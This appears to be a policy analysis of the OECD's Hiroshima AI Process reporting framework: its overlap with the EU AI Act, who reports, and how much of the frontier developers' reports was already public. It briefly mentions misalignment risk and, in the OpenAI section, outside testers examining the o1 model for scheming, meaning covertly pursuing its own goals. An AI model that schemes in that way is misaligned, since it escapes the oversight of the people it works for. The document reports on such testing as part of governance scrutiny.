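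To show that practices spread, the OECD would need cases in which a company read about a safeguard in another company's report and then adopted it. The Tokyo study contains no such cases, but it could hardly have found any because it took place within weeks of the first publication. The yearly updates may eventually provide better evidence. If practices do spread, most of the benefit would again go to companies, particularly small ones without a governance team, though a government could also borrow from the reports when it writes guidance for its own agencies.

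### One report for several sets of rules

Companies with customers in many countries are keenest on interoperability, meaning that work done for one set of rules also counts towards others. Salesforce gives the example of a global bank that uses AI agents. The bank needs interpretable records of an agent's reasoning in the European Union, while US regulators look for discriminatory effects and Singapore's monetary authority applies its own principles. The bank can either build to the strictest rules everywhere, which is expensive, or leave some markets out. Salesforce calls the framework a "diplomatic bridge" that would make a company's safety commitments in San Francisco count in Tokyo and Brussels.

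Amanda Craig, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, made a more modest case in the OECD's 2025 press release, saying that the framework could streamline reporting and help organisations agree on what they should report.

Microsoft and Salesforce both submitted reports in the first round. Microsoft also helped shape the original framework, and Salesforce contributed to version 2.0. Salesforce sells an agent platform to businesses in the EU, the United States and Japan, so it would save money if one set of documents satisfied everybody. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but Salesforce supports it with illustrations, not figures or a case in which a regulator accepted a report. It also compares the framework to the security standard for payment cards, which let small shops accept cards around the world. But card companies impose that standard by contract, and a shop that ignores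 it can lose the right to take cards, which weakens the comparison.

The best test so far is a comparison with the EU AI Act, the union's binding law on AI. In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, mapped version 2.0 against the Act and its Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter present the results in *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog post that gives their own views, not the OECD's. They report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the rules. About 46% of all the questions therefore align at least partially.

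These percentages measure how much of the questionnaire the EU rules cover. Before using its report in Brussels, a company would need to know how much of the EU rules the questionnaire covers, which the percentages don't show. Ségerie and Salter therefore claim only that a company can reuse the evidence it prepared for the EU when it fills in the OECD's form. The company still has to do all the EU work. The overlap makes the voluntary report easier to write, which may lead more companies to report, but it does not yet give Salesforce's bank a single document for every market.

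Ségerie and Salter themselves say the main differences are that the OECD's framework is voluntary and its reports are public. The two systems also differ greatly in their enforcement powers. The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | Version 2.0 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
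|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, although developers may comply without following the Code of Practice |
| Who takes part | Developers and deployers that choose to report | Developers that offer such models in the EU |
| Who sees the information | Anyone | Mainly EU regulators |
| What the authority can do | Ask for more information, or remove an organisation from its list | Request information, obtain access to models, or recall them |

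A government outside the EU has no right to see the information a developer gives the Commission, but it can read whatever the developer repeats in a public report. Ségerie and Salter see such reports as a way for companies to make their EU practices visible to a wider audience. This access is the main way interoperability could help outside governments. How much it helps depends on the developer, which decides what to repeat and has to leave out confidential material.

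The connection to Japanese law is loose too. Japan's AI Act of 2025 emphasises transparency and accountability, and the government plans to align its national guidelines with the Hiroshima process. But Ema told the November audience that a report does not by itself satisfy the Act. A report can still help a company work out what it might have to disclose.

### Reaching companies and countries that no single law covers

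The OECD describes its framework as the "only international framework" through which organisations report on their efforts to promote trustworthy AI. A national law applies within a country's borders or, like the EU's, to companies that want access to a particular market. Because the framework is voluntary, a Canadian telecoms company and a Korean school can both report through it without a treaty. Iida called expanding the framework into a global standard a strategy that the G7, the OECD and all other relevant countries share.

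Japan and the OECD held an event on the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, with the Indian IT company Infosys as a co-host, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Infosys later pledged to use version 2.0, according to the list published by the OECD (2026). Ema and colleagues point out in their handbook that a small company needs no formal audit and can keep its answers short. However, reports have to be in English, which Iida acknowledged places a considerable burden on Japanese companies.

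Unlike a law, voluntary reporting covers only organisations that choose to take part, and the companies a government most needs information from may have the most to lose by reporting. The OECD's eligibility rule also excludes organisations based in some of the countries that support the process, though officials there can read the reports, which are public.

In the handbook, Ema and colleagues write that policymakers can use the reports to understand how AI is currently governed, draft regulations and guidelines, and see where companies need support. A ministry writing its first AI rules could save months by reading how two dozen organisations assign responsibility for AI, handle incidents and check their suppliers. It would also know more about what to ask of companies at home. For a model built abroad, it would still depend on what the developer chose to reveal.

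## The case that the reports are too general to inform outsiders

The main criticism of the framework is that people outside the reporting companies learn little from the answers. The argument has five premises:

1. The answers are high-level.
2. They mix what a company does with what it plans to do.
3. They contain few numbers.
4. Nobody checks them.
5. Readers cannot compare one company's answers with another's.

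If all five premises hold, an official could read every report and still have no good basis for a decision about a model or its developer. Bogen and colleagues supply most of the evidence for them but don't accept the conclusion. They call the framework a significant advance in international AI governance and want the OECD to improve it.

### How Bogen and colleagues studied the first round

The ten researchers, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published their study in January 2026. They read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, ran a survey, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. Unlike the Tokyo researchers, they also sought out people who knew little about the framework and organisations that knew it but had not reported.

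The researchers recruited the survey's 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results don't represent the AI community as a whole. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness is probably lower among officials who don't follow AI policy mailing lists.

The survey provides little evidence on whether governments learn anything from the reports. The questionnaire that Bogen and colleagues published with the study includes questions about whether other organisations' reports were useful for a respondent's own AI policies and for choosing partners, but none about whether a report had ever informed a regulation or an inspection. They also asked reporting organisations whether the exercise had encouraged internal changes, but the study doesn't give the number who answered yes, maybe or no. The findings about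 the reports themselves are more reliable, because anyone can check them against the published texts.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the reporting companies, are general donors to Brookings. Joshua Meltzer, one of the researchers, worked on the study as a Brookings fellow and moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services before it was published. The study discloses both facts and states that donations did not influence its conclusions. The acknowledgements also thank Amanda Craig for feedback. She is presumably the Microsoft policy specialist who praised the framework in the OECD's press release. These ties do not undermine the criticisms, since several are unflattering to the donors, but they are a reason for caution about the proposed remedies, which are all voluntary.

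### High-level answers and links

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were high-level, even those that gave more detail than other companies' answers. On privacy, companies tended to report that they had policies and practices, which an official could have assumed of any large company. They gave few specifics, such as how they obscure personal details in training data. Answers about who is responsible for risks and how companies put safeguards into practice were even less informative.

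The reports are too general partly because many version 1 questions were worded for yes-or-no answers. The answers about responsibility were among the weakest, which makes it harder to defend the reports on the grounds that they should give an overview of an organisation.

Not every report is too general, though. Some small developers wrote detailed, audit-style reports that cited several standards, apparently to look more mature than their size suggested. In the second round, one micro-enterprise gave a specific, useful answer without needing a large compliance department. According to Russo and Choi, it wrote that it assesses which tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

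About a third of the organisations in the first round linked extensively to outside pages. Bogen and colleagues distinguish organisations that answered the question and added links for readers who wanted more, those that gave a link instead of a real answer, and those that wrote nearly everything in the form and hardly linked at all. Heavy linking was more common among large firms with a lot of published documentation, while smaller firms had less to link to and had to write their answers out.

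This led Bogen and colleagues to a finding they call paradoxical: companies under intense public scrutiny, which could give the most detail, may give less. A likely explanation is that such a company already has a safety framework and system cards whose wording its lawyers have approved. Any new sentence is a commitment that a journalist or regulator could quote back at it, whereas linking to the existing documents adds no such risk. A small firm has fewer critics and more to gain from being noticed.

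The finding is plausible but tentative, as the "may" suggests. The study does not report how many organisations have each habit or name the companies in each group. Page counts fit the pattern only loosely. In Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, one more than the report from Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. But OpenAI's has 30 and Microsoft's has 60, the most of any organisation.

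A link can give an official the detail that a report leaves out, if the linked document answers the question. But the company can edit or delete the page, so a reader who returns a year later may not find what the company originally relied on. Changes in policy then become hard to trace, and tracking changes over time is one of the main reasons to have regular reports.

### Plans and missing numbers

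Most organisations' reports did not clearly separate the governance measures they had put in place from those they were planning or trying out. If a hospital regulator reads that a supplier has a process for reporting AI incidents, for example, it needs to know whether that process covers every product today or is a trial in one department.

Companies have no good excuse for this ambiguity, since they know which of their measures are in use and could tell readers without revealing secrets. The OECD's attestation does not solve the problem, because a sentence that can describe either a plan or a practice is not false in either case. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should mark the difference, which would add a few words to each answer.

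The lack of numbers is easier to defend. Organisations described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show whether these worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the framework's design, since the OECD built it to document and compare approaches, not to judge their effectiveness. Each figure also applies only to a particular model and test, so a company with thirty products could not give one meaningful error rate. A low error rate on an easy test would also mislead readers more than giving no rate.

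But this defence applies only to figures about models. A company could also report figures about itself, such as the share of its releases that outside testers examined, how many launches it delayed over safety concerns, or how long it usually takes to fix a reported flaw. These figures suit a report on a whole organisation, and few of them would help an attacker or a competitor. Readers could also use them to check whether a written process ever changes what the company does. An outside government would probably learn more from the number of delayed launches than from several pages about the committee that can delay them.

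### Verification

The OECD does not assess whether the answers in the reports are accurate. Outsiders can check some claims themselves, such as a company's statement that it publishes system cards. They cannot check claims about what happens inside the company in the same way, and those are the claims a foreign government most needs help with.

Bogen and colleagues propose a middle way, in which companies state whether an independent auditor has reviewed any part of the report, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD would need no inspectors and no access to models, and an official could give more weight to the audited parts. But companies would choose both the auditor and the questions, so an audit might cover only what a company does well, although readers could see which auditor and questions the company chose.

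Audits would do little for the vaguest answers. An auditor can confirm that a company tests every major release with at least two outside teams, but has almost nothing to check in a statement that the company takes testing seriously. The OECD would therefore need more specific answers before verification could be of much use. Bogen and colleagues warn that if the reports don't show how companies carry out what they describe, readers and the companies themselves may come to see them as one more compliance task or a public relations exercise.

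### Comparison

First-round organisations did not agree on what a report should be about. Bogen and colleagues sorted the 24 reports by scope and point of view.

| Choice | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | |
| Practices across the whole company | 13 |
| A mix of company-wide policy and specific models | 10 |
| Mainly specific models | 1 |
| **Point of view** | |
| Developer | 8 |
| Deployer | 6 |
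| Mixed or other | 10 |

Half of the reports were 17 pages or shorter. About a third of the organisations answered some questions by referring to their earlier answers. TELUS Digital, which does not deploy advanced AI systems, marked several sections "not applicable", and the organisation Data Privacy and AI described the advice it gives clients. Telecoms operators and IT services firms mostly described how AI fits into their existing company-wide risk management and wrote little about the risks of frontier models.

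*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, describes the same problem. It notes wide variance in the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports and attributes part of it to the unstructured form. At an event in Paris in February 2025, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, raised a related doubt about a different set of voluntary commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul, to which companies had just responded. According to MLex, she said that Cohere had concentrated on privacy, security and languages, while others wrote about "more sci fi, long-term risks". She questioned how actionable such commitments would be in the long run and wished policymakers luck in reconciling the answers, but she credited the OECD with standardising some of the questions.

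The first round showed that standard questions alone don't produce comparable answers. But governments need less comparison than this criticism assumes. An official interested in frontier risk needs to compare only a handful of developers with one another, not OpenAI with a Korean school. A patient reader could compare those developers even from open-ended answers, at least where the companies chose to address the same point.

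The counts that version 2.0 makes possible further weaken the premise. Russo and Choi report, for example, that 20 of the 26 organisations with AI agents describe specific practices for identifying the agents' risks. The count doesn't show whether the other six have no such practices or didn't write about them, and a government that compares organisations' claims might easily think it is comparing their safety.

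Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from its report if readers can't distinguish it from a weak company's. Companies with gaps in their practices have reason to oppose any format that would expose those gaps. The scheme needs both kinds of company to volunteer, so the OECD can't simply choose a more revealing format to benefit the stronger ones.

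### Risks that a company need not name

Saeri and colleagues object that even version 2.0 doesn't require a company to name its risks or match safeguards to them, so an outsider can't judge whether the company's risk management addresses the right problems.

Their own data suggest what companies leave out when they can choose what to disclose. The researchers searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Hiroshima reports where they found them, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. A panel of 272 experts had rated dangerous capabilities among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030, but only 4% of the 100 largest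 companies mentioned them.

Saeri and colleagues left out system cards, where a developer is most likely to discuss misalignment, and their sample of listed companies did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. They also collected most of the documents before version 2.0 existed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample help fund the research group. The study does show that a form can't be relied on to bring up severe risks if it leaves that choice to companies, but it doesn't show that second-round reports omit them.

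Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of version 2.0's tick-boxes name specific areas of risk, and for its other improvements they cite a June 2026 article by Ségerie and Salter, *Version 2 of the Hiroshima Process is good news for AI transparency*. But a company can still avoid the subject if it wants to.

Companies might object that naming their risks would help attackers or competitors. Saeri and colleagues reply that a company can acknowledge security vulnerabilities as a risk without describing its defences, which seems right for most risks. American listed companies must already publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report the details of incidents to regulators in confidence. Lawyers may worry more about liability, since a company that has named a risk can't later claim it didn't know about it, but the public would benefit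 from the disclosure for the same reason.

Saeri and colleagues offer the most hopeful answer to the critics. They point out that climate reporting also began with inconsistent voluntary statements, followed by a common framework and then legal requirements. According to research they cite, listed companies in the United Kingdom cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the country made them report those emissions. On this view, thin reports are an early stage that gives regulators a shared vocabulary. But the cut came after a legal duty to report a quantity measured in tonnes, so the comparison supports mandatory reporting with numbers much better than voluntary descriptions.

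### Which recommendations the OECD took up

The OECD launched version 2.0 four months after Bogen and colleagues published their recommendations. Some of the changes may not have come from those recommendations, because the G7 ministers had already asked for more understandable reports in December 2025. The table shows where the new version matches the recommendations.

| Recommendation | In version 2.0? |
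|---|---|
| Mix structured and open-ended questions | Yes |
| Fit the questions to an organisation's role | Partly: the OECD labels questions by role, but only one is for model developers alone |
| Ask who has authority over high-risk decisions | Yes, for decisions to deploy a model or system |
| Separate existing measures from planned ones | Barely: companies can mark controls on AI agents as "not currently implemented" |
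| Add quantitative measurements | No, except for facts such as company size and optional compliance costs |
| Show which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed | No, although companies can report outside red teaming |
| Update reports after a major incident or jump in capability | No: the cycle is yearly |
| Admit organisations from every Friends Group country | No |
| Offer a separate, lighter form to organisations with limited capacity | No: the OECD simplified the main form |

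The OECD mostly adopted the advice that makes reports easier to write and compare, but did much less to make them easier to trust. The boxes for independent red teaming and for the involvement of a national AI safety institute are a start on audits, but they concern the testing of models and don't show which of the company's answers an outsider has confirmed.

Bogen and colleagues wanted metrics to help readers compare organisations and models, and to show companies what they gain from the effort. The optional figures on staff time and annual expense serve only the second purpose, and they cover costs but not benefits.

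The last row of the table may matter most. Bogen and colleagues suggested a lighter form so that small organisations could take part without "lowering expectations for the main framework". The OECD instead streamlined the single form that everyone uses, so the looser wording on evaluation results applies to frontier developers such as Google as well as to small companies.

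## Who reports and who does not

A government can learn from the reporting framework only about the companies that use it. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 25 first-round reports and 35 second-round reports. Sixteen organisations had reported in both rounds, so 44 had reported at least once.

### Reports by country

| Country | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
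| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The second round drew ten more reports than the first, and ten of its reports came from France. Each round drew reports from nine countries, and only five reports in each came from outside the G7. No organisation in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has reported. No organisation in Italy or the United Kingdom has reported either, although Italy chaired the drafting of the questionnaire and the UK took part in the 2024 pilot.

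Participation seems to follow promotion by the host government. Japan started the Hiroshima process and supplied the most reports in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026. The French presidency's press file for the May ministerial meeting, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), included the aim of getting developers to share their risk management practices publicly. The United States takes over in 2027, which would be an obvious time to press the American companies that have not reported.

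### Reports by type of organisation

The list does not include organisation types, so the grouping below is roughly by main business. Amazon and several of the large Japanese companies also build their own language models.

| Type | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | 4 |
| Other specialist model developers | 2 | 1 |
| Large technology, telecoms and IT services companies | 12 | 10 |
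| Specialised software, data and consulting firms | 6 | 18 |
| Schools and public services | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Nearly all the growth is in the fourth row. The newcomers there include the French legal research company Jus Mundi, the French freelance marketplace Malt, and the Japanese health technology company Ubie. The Paris transport operator RATP is also new and appears in the last row with the Korean school.

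Large companies dominated the first round. Bogen and colleagues counted 18 organisations with at least 250 employees among the 24 that had reported by late November 2025, three with 50 to 249, and three with fewer than ten. None had between 10 and 49. Infosys, another large company, reported in December. Many of the second-round newcomers appear to be small, but the list does not show exactly how many, and version 2.0 makes the question about size optional.

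### Which frontier developers report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds, and Google almost certainly has too. The second-round list has an American row with no name. The first-round list also has an unnamed row, dated 18 April 2025, the day Google published its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The OECD's list of pledges from May 2026 has an empty cell where "Google" would fall in alphabetical order.

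Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, reported for the first time in 2026. It is the only specialist model developer among the 19 newcomers.

The OECD's list gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date of all 31 reports submitted between June and September. Anthropic's report and the nameless one are from the second quarter, so if the dates are right, both were about three months old when the OECD published them.

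Neither list includes a report from Meta, xAI or Mistral AI. All three could take part, since the United States and France are OECD members. Of the three, only Mistral has pledged to report. Meta's absence is a loss for governments of countries without a frontier developer, because organisations in many countries have built products on its openly available Llama models.

Meta's Alexandr Wang and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, were among the 12 technology leaders invited to the Evian summit in June 2026, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). G7 leaders could question them there in person, but a Kenyan or Vietnamese ministry has no such access and would have more use for a public report.

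The list doesn't include companies' reasons for not reporting. Unfamiliarity with the framework is an unlikely reason for a company of Meta's size, and Bogen and colleagues found that organisations that knew the framework well did not always report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that advised on its design had submitted a report by late 2025. A developer may also choose not to report because it expects awkward questions about its safety practices. An official who reads only the reports will see the companies most willing to describe their practices and could easily form too favourable a view of the industry.

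### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer has reported, and the OECD's eligibility rule appears to bar them. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI. It also does not appear to have adhered to the OECD Recommendation on AI, although it endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which draw on that Recommendation. It is unclear whether a Chinese company could report through a subsidiary in an eligible country, such as Japan.

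However, opening the framework to China might not change much. EU law requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, wherever they are based. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. A voluntary questionnaire would probably not be much better than this legal duty at getting Chinese developers to disclose information.

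This leaves a large gap in the framework's coverage of frontier AI. AIAL notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is reportedly comparable in capability to the larger American models. A government whose agencies or companies use such a model will find nothing about its developer in either round.

### Pledges and missing second reports

The OECD's May 2026 pledge list has 55 names and one empty cell, which may be Google's. Counting Google, 21 of the 56 had reported under version 2.0 by the end of November.

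| Organisations that pledged in May 2026 | Pledges | Reports by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Had reported in the first round | 16 | 11 |
| Had not reported before | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 21 |

About two thirds of the pledgers that had reported before had kept their pledge, compared with only a quarter of those that had not. Those still to report include Mistral, the IT services companies Capgemini and Sopra Steria, the German online retailer Zalando, and H Company, a French developer of AI agents. Fourteen of the 35 reports came from organisations that are not on the pledge list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

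Calling the 35 outstanding pledges broken would be unfair, because the pledge set no date and organisations can submit at any time. The OECD first encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but it has since extended that date to 15 January 2027. Late reports may still come. In the first round, all thirteen companies that pledged in February 2025 eventually reported, though Amazon's report appeared only on 31 October, more than six months after the target date.

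Still, reporting has slowed. Only four reports have appeared since 2 October, none from an organisation on the pledge list. At that rate, most of the pledges will still be unfulfilled in January unless the new deadline prompts more organisations to report.

Nine first-round reporters have no second report so far:

| Organisation | First report published | Pledged in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| West Lake Research & Education Service | March 2025 | No |
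| AI21 Labs | March 2025 | No |
| Preferred Networks | April 2025 | Yes |
| KYP.ai | April 2025 | Yes |
| SoftBank | April 2025 | Yes |
| TELUS Digital | May 2025 | No |
| Milestone | October 2025 | No |
| Amazon | October 2025 | Yes |
| ABEJA | November 2025 | Yes |

Some of these gaps mean little. At the end of November, ABEJA's yearly report was less than two weeks overdue and Amazon's was a month overdue. TELUS Digital's parent company did report again. The gaps for SoftBank and Preferred Networks are more surprising, because both companies are from Japan, which has promoted the framework the longest, and their first reports were more than 19 months old.

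In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. The total at that point was 25 reports, only six more than in the first batch a year earlier, so the ministers must have based their praise largely on the pledges.

### Friends Group countries whose organisations cannot report

Bogen and colleagues found that the OECD's rule excludes organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process through the Friends Group.

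| Countries | Situation |
|---|---|
| Brunei, Cambodia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | Organisations excluded |
| Indonesia, Thailand | Organisations excluded for now, but both countries are in the process of joining the OECD |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus | Unclear, because the EU's adherence to the OECD Recommendation may or may not cover organisations in its member states |

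The firm count is therefore ten as of January 2026. The Friends Group has since grown by about a dozen countries, so the number may have risen.

The exclusion fits poorly with the rest of the G7's programme. Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to lead workshops on a framework that Thai companies can't use. Kenya's digital minister was a guest at the Paris meeting where the G7 ministers praised the framework. At the same meeting, Japan's State Minister Noriko Horiuchi called for more developing countries in the Friends Group and more participation in the revised framework, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan, 2026). Under the present rule, adding countries to the Friends Group does not help increase participation in the framework unless those countries also join one of the OECD's schemes.

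The United Arab Emirates, which has developed its own family of large language models, Falcon, is probably the most important of the excluded countries for information about frontier AI. Elsewhere, exclusion mainly hurts local firms, which lose a chance to show foreign customers how they manage risk, and ministries, which can't point those firms to an international questionnaire instead of writing their own. Admitting organisations from every Friends Group country, as Bogen and colleagues recommend, would add little work for the OECD, since its staff do not assess the answers.

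### Wider reach or less focus on the frontier

The OECD wanted more small firms and deployers to report. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued in the press release for the launch of version 2.0 that reports from many kinds of organisation would help AI spread to every industry and to small firms as well as large ones. By that standard the second round is a fair start. Most of the harm or benefit people experience from AI depends partly on the organisation that deploys it, and a transport ministry may learn more from RATP's report than from OpenAI's. Deployers also face new questions about AI agents. Russo and Choi found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported by September build or deploy agents, for purposes that include customer service, legal research and healthcare.

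The second round added many kinds of business but no new regions, and more than half of the newcomers are French. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants to see how organisations in a similar economy manage AI will find only Infosys, a multinational with customers around the world.

The opposite worry is that small firms crowd out frontier developers. There is little sign that any frontier developer has been driven away, since all four reported again, but their share of the reports fell from 16% to 11%. The fall matters much more for pooled statistics than for an official who reads the four reports directly. If all four frontier developers adopted a safeguard and nobody else did, the OECD would report it as a practice of about one organisation in nine.

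The OECD could largely fix this by publishing separate counts for model developers, application developers and deployers. Version 2.0 already requires every organisation to state its role. Visitors to the website can search the reports by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by the organisation's role or size. Bogen and colleagues recommended filters for both in January 2026.

However, a better search page would not bring in Meta or xAI, and a shorter form probably wouldn't either, because a company with thousands of engineers can spare someone for three or four hours. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group governments and large deployers count a good report in a supplier's favour when they buy AI systems or fund projects. One small ministry has little influence over a company of Meta's size, but dozens of governments asking for the same report would have more.

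## How much of the frontier developers' reports was already public

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the four frontier developers that reported in the first round. If their reports only repeated what was on their websites, officials could have gathered the same information themselves with some effort. Readers can check whether this is so, because the OECD publishes the answers in full and the companies often name their sources.

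In this test, an answer counts as a pointer only if it refers the reader to another public document and adds nothing else, not even the word "yes". This rule favors the companies, because a trivial sentence counts as much as a detailed one.

### Anthropic's 33 pointers

Anthropic (2025) answered the 39 questions of version 1 in ten pages, and the questions fill a good part of those pages. Thirty-three of the answers refer readers elsewhere.

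| Section | Questions | Pointers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 7 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Authenticating and tracing AI content | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 33 |

All 33 refer the reader to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the part of its website that describes its safety practices. A few also name a second document, such as the system card for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different counting rule would change the total only slightly. One of the 33 briefly mentions how Anthropic trains its models, and giving credit for that would lower the total to 32. Three of the other six answers combine a pointer with a sentence or two of text, and giving no credit for that text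 would raise the total from 33 to 36.

Anthropic answered all of Section 2, the most demanding part of the questionnaire, by referring readers to material elsewhere. Question 2g, for example, has five parts, including how the company protects unreleased model weights, how often it reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five with one sentence that names two parts of the Hub.

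Anthropic gave the same pointer, word for word, in answer to question 1c on testing and question 2b on how tests inform the response to risks. It also gave a single answer to the questions on reducing the economic and environmental risks of AI and on increasing its benefits. The Hub may well cover all of these subjects, but the reader has to work out which passage answers which question.

The six remaining answers have some content of their own:

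- **Incident reports (1d).** Anthropic uses them to identify risks. The whole answer is "Yes".
- **Public documentation (3a).** Anthropic publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release, and its public documents include every kind of information that the question lists.
- **Governance (4a).** Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form ties it to a stated mission as well as to profit.
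- **Staff training (4b).** All staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that. They also learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, when they join, and hear updates at company-wide meetings.
- **Sharing information on incidents (4f).** Anthropic has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.
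- **Telling users that they are dealing with AI (5a).** Anthropic does this through sign-up messages, its terms of service, reminders during conversations and guidance for developers.

Little of this was new in April 2025. The Frontier Model Forum had already announced the agreement, and Anthropic links to the announcement. Anyone who opens a Claude account can see the reminders. The answer on staff training is the most likely exception, because outsiders can't watch a company train its employees. But it adds little, since Anthropic does not describe what staff learn about the policy or what they should do if they think the company is breaching it.

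Anthropic also left all seven optional comment boxes empty. Bogen and colleagues distinguish three uses of links, and Anthropic's is clearly the one in which the link replaces the answer.

### Where OpenAI's answers came from

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), by contrast, consists of prose and bulleted lists, and none of its 39 answers merely refers to another public document. Four do little more than refer to other answers in the same report, and one of those references seems to be a mistake. Question 6c asks about projects that support AI safety and tools for evaluating risk, but OpenAI refers the reader to its answer on labels and watermarks for AI-generated content.

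A company can restate previously published material as easily as it can link to it. OpenAI does so openly, citing a source for many of its most specific statements.

| Statement in OpenAI's report | Public source that OpenAI cites |
|---|---|
| More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o before launch. They spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries | GPT-4o system card |
| A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development | Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework |
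| The independent testers Apollo and METR examined the model o1, Apollo for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) and METR for its ability to work autonomously and do AI research | o1 system card |
| Six measures protect advanced AI infrastructure, such as isolating networks and customers from one another | Blog post on secure infrastructure |
| The security firm SpecterOps helps to simulate attacks on OpenAI's systems | Blog post on security and artificial general intelligence |

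The red-teaming figures are the most concrete information OpenAI gave about its safety testing, but they cover only the launch of one model, which was almost a year old when OpenAI submitted the report. OpenAI had since published system cards for newer models, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, but the report gives no equivalent figures for them. The figures also describe only the testing effort, such as how many languages the testers spoke, and not how often the testers got the model to do something dangerous. That information is in the model's system card, which was already public.

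In its report, OpenAI mentions the agreements it signed with the American and British AI safety institutes in August 2024 and says it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It does not summarise what either institute found.

### What OpenAI seems to have added

The passage most likely to contain new information is OpenAI's description, in its first answer, of the enterprise risk framework it uses to manage risks to the whole business. OpenAI sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security, reputational and operational. It then rates each risk by how likely it is and how much it could affect users, the public and OpenAI itself. Depending on the rating, OpenAI accepts the risk, reduces it, or treats it as unacceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, OpenAI redesigns or avoids the activity, or passes the decision to someone more senior.

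This reads like an account of internal procedure rather than an extract from a published policy, although parts of it may have appeared elsewhere, such as in material for corporate customers. A system card would not normally contain it, so it gives some support to the OECD's argument that a report on a whole organisation can add something to documents about single models.

OpenAI's report mentions "defined risk thresholds" without defining them, so the reader can't tell how likely or how harmful something has to be before OpenAI calls it unacceptable. This is the information an outside government would most want. The four types of risk in the report are general enough to apply to a bank or an airline.

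A few other answers are similar. OpenAI records identified risks in a register, assigns each one an owner and tracks it until it is resolved. After a significant incident, staff review the root cause and keep the records for audits. These are sensible practices, and it is mildly reassuring that OpenAI confirms them in public, but an official could have guessed most of them.

OpenAI's answer on who approves a release is more useful. Before the company deploys a frontier model, a group of senior leaders from different parts of the company reviews the safety evaluations and makes recommendations to management, which decides. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and a joint board with Microsoft reviews some launches "in certain circumstances". OpenAI doesn't say what those circumstances are or what happens if management rejects the recommendations. It also says that its system cards,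 Preparedness Framework and website describe its governance, so even this answer may contain little that is new.

OpenAI acknowledges that it describes its training data only "at a high level" because it weighs the value of disclosure against protecting its trade secrets. Officials who need more detail therefore know not to expect it from OpenAI's reporting under the OECD framework.

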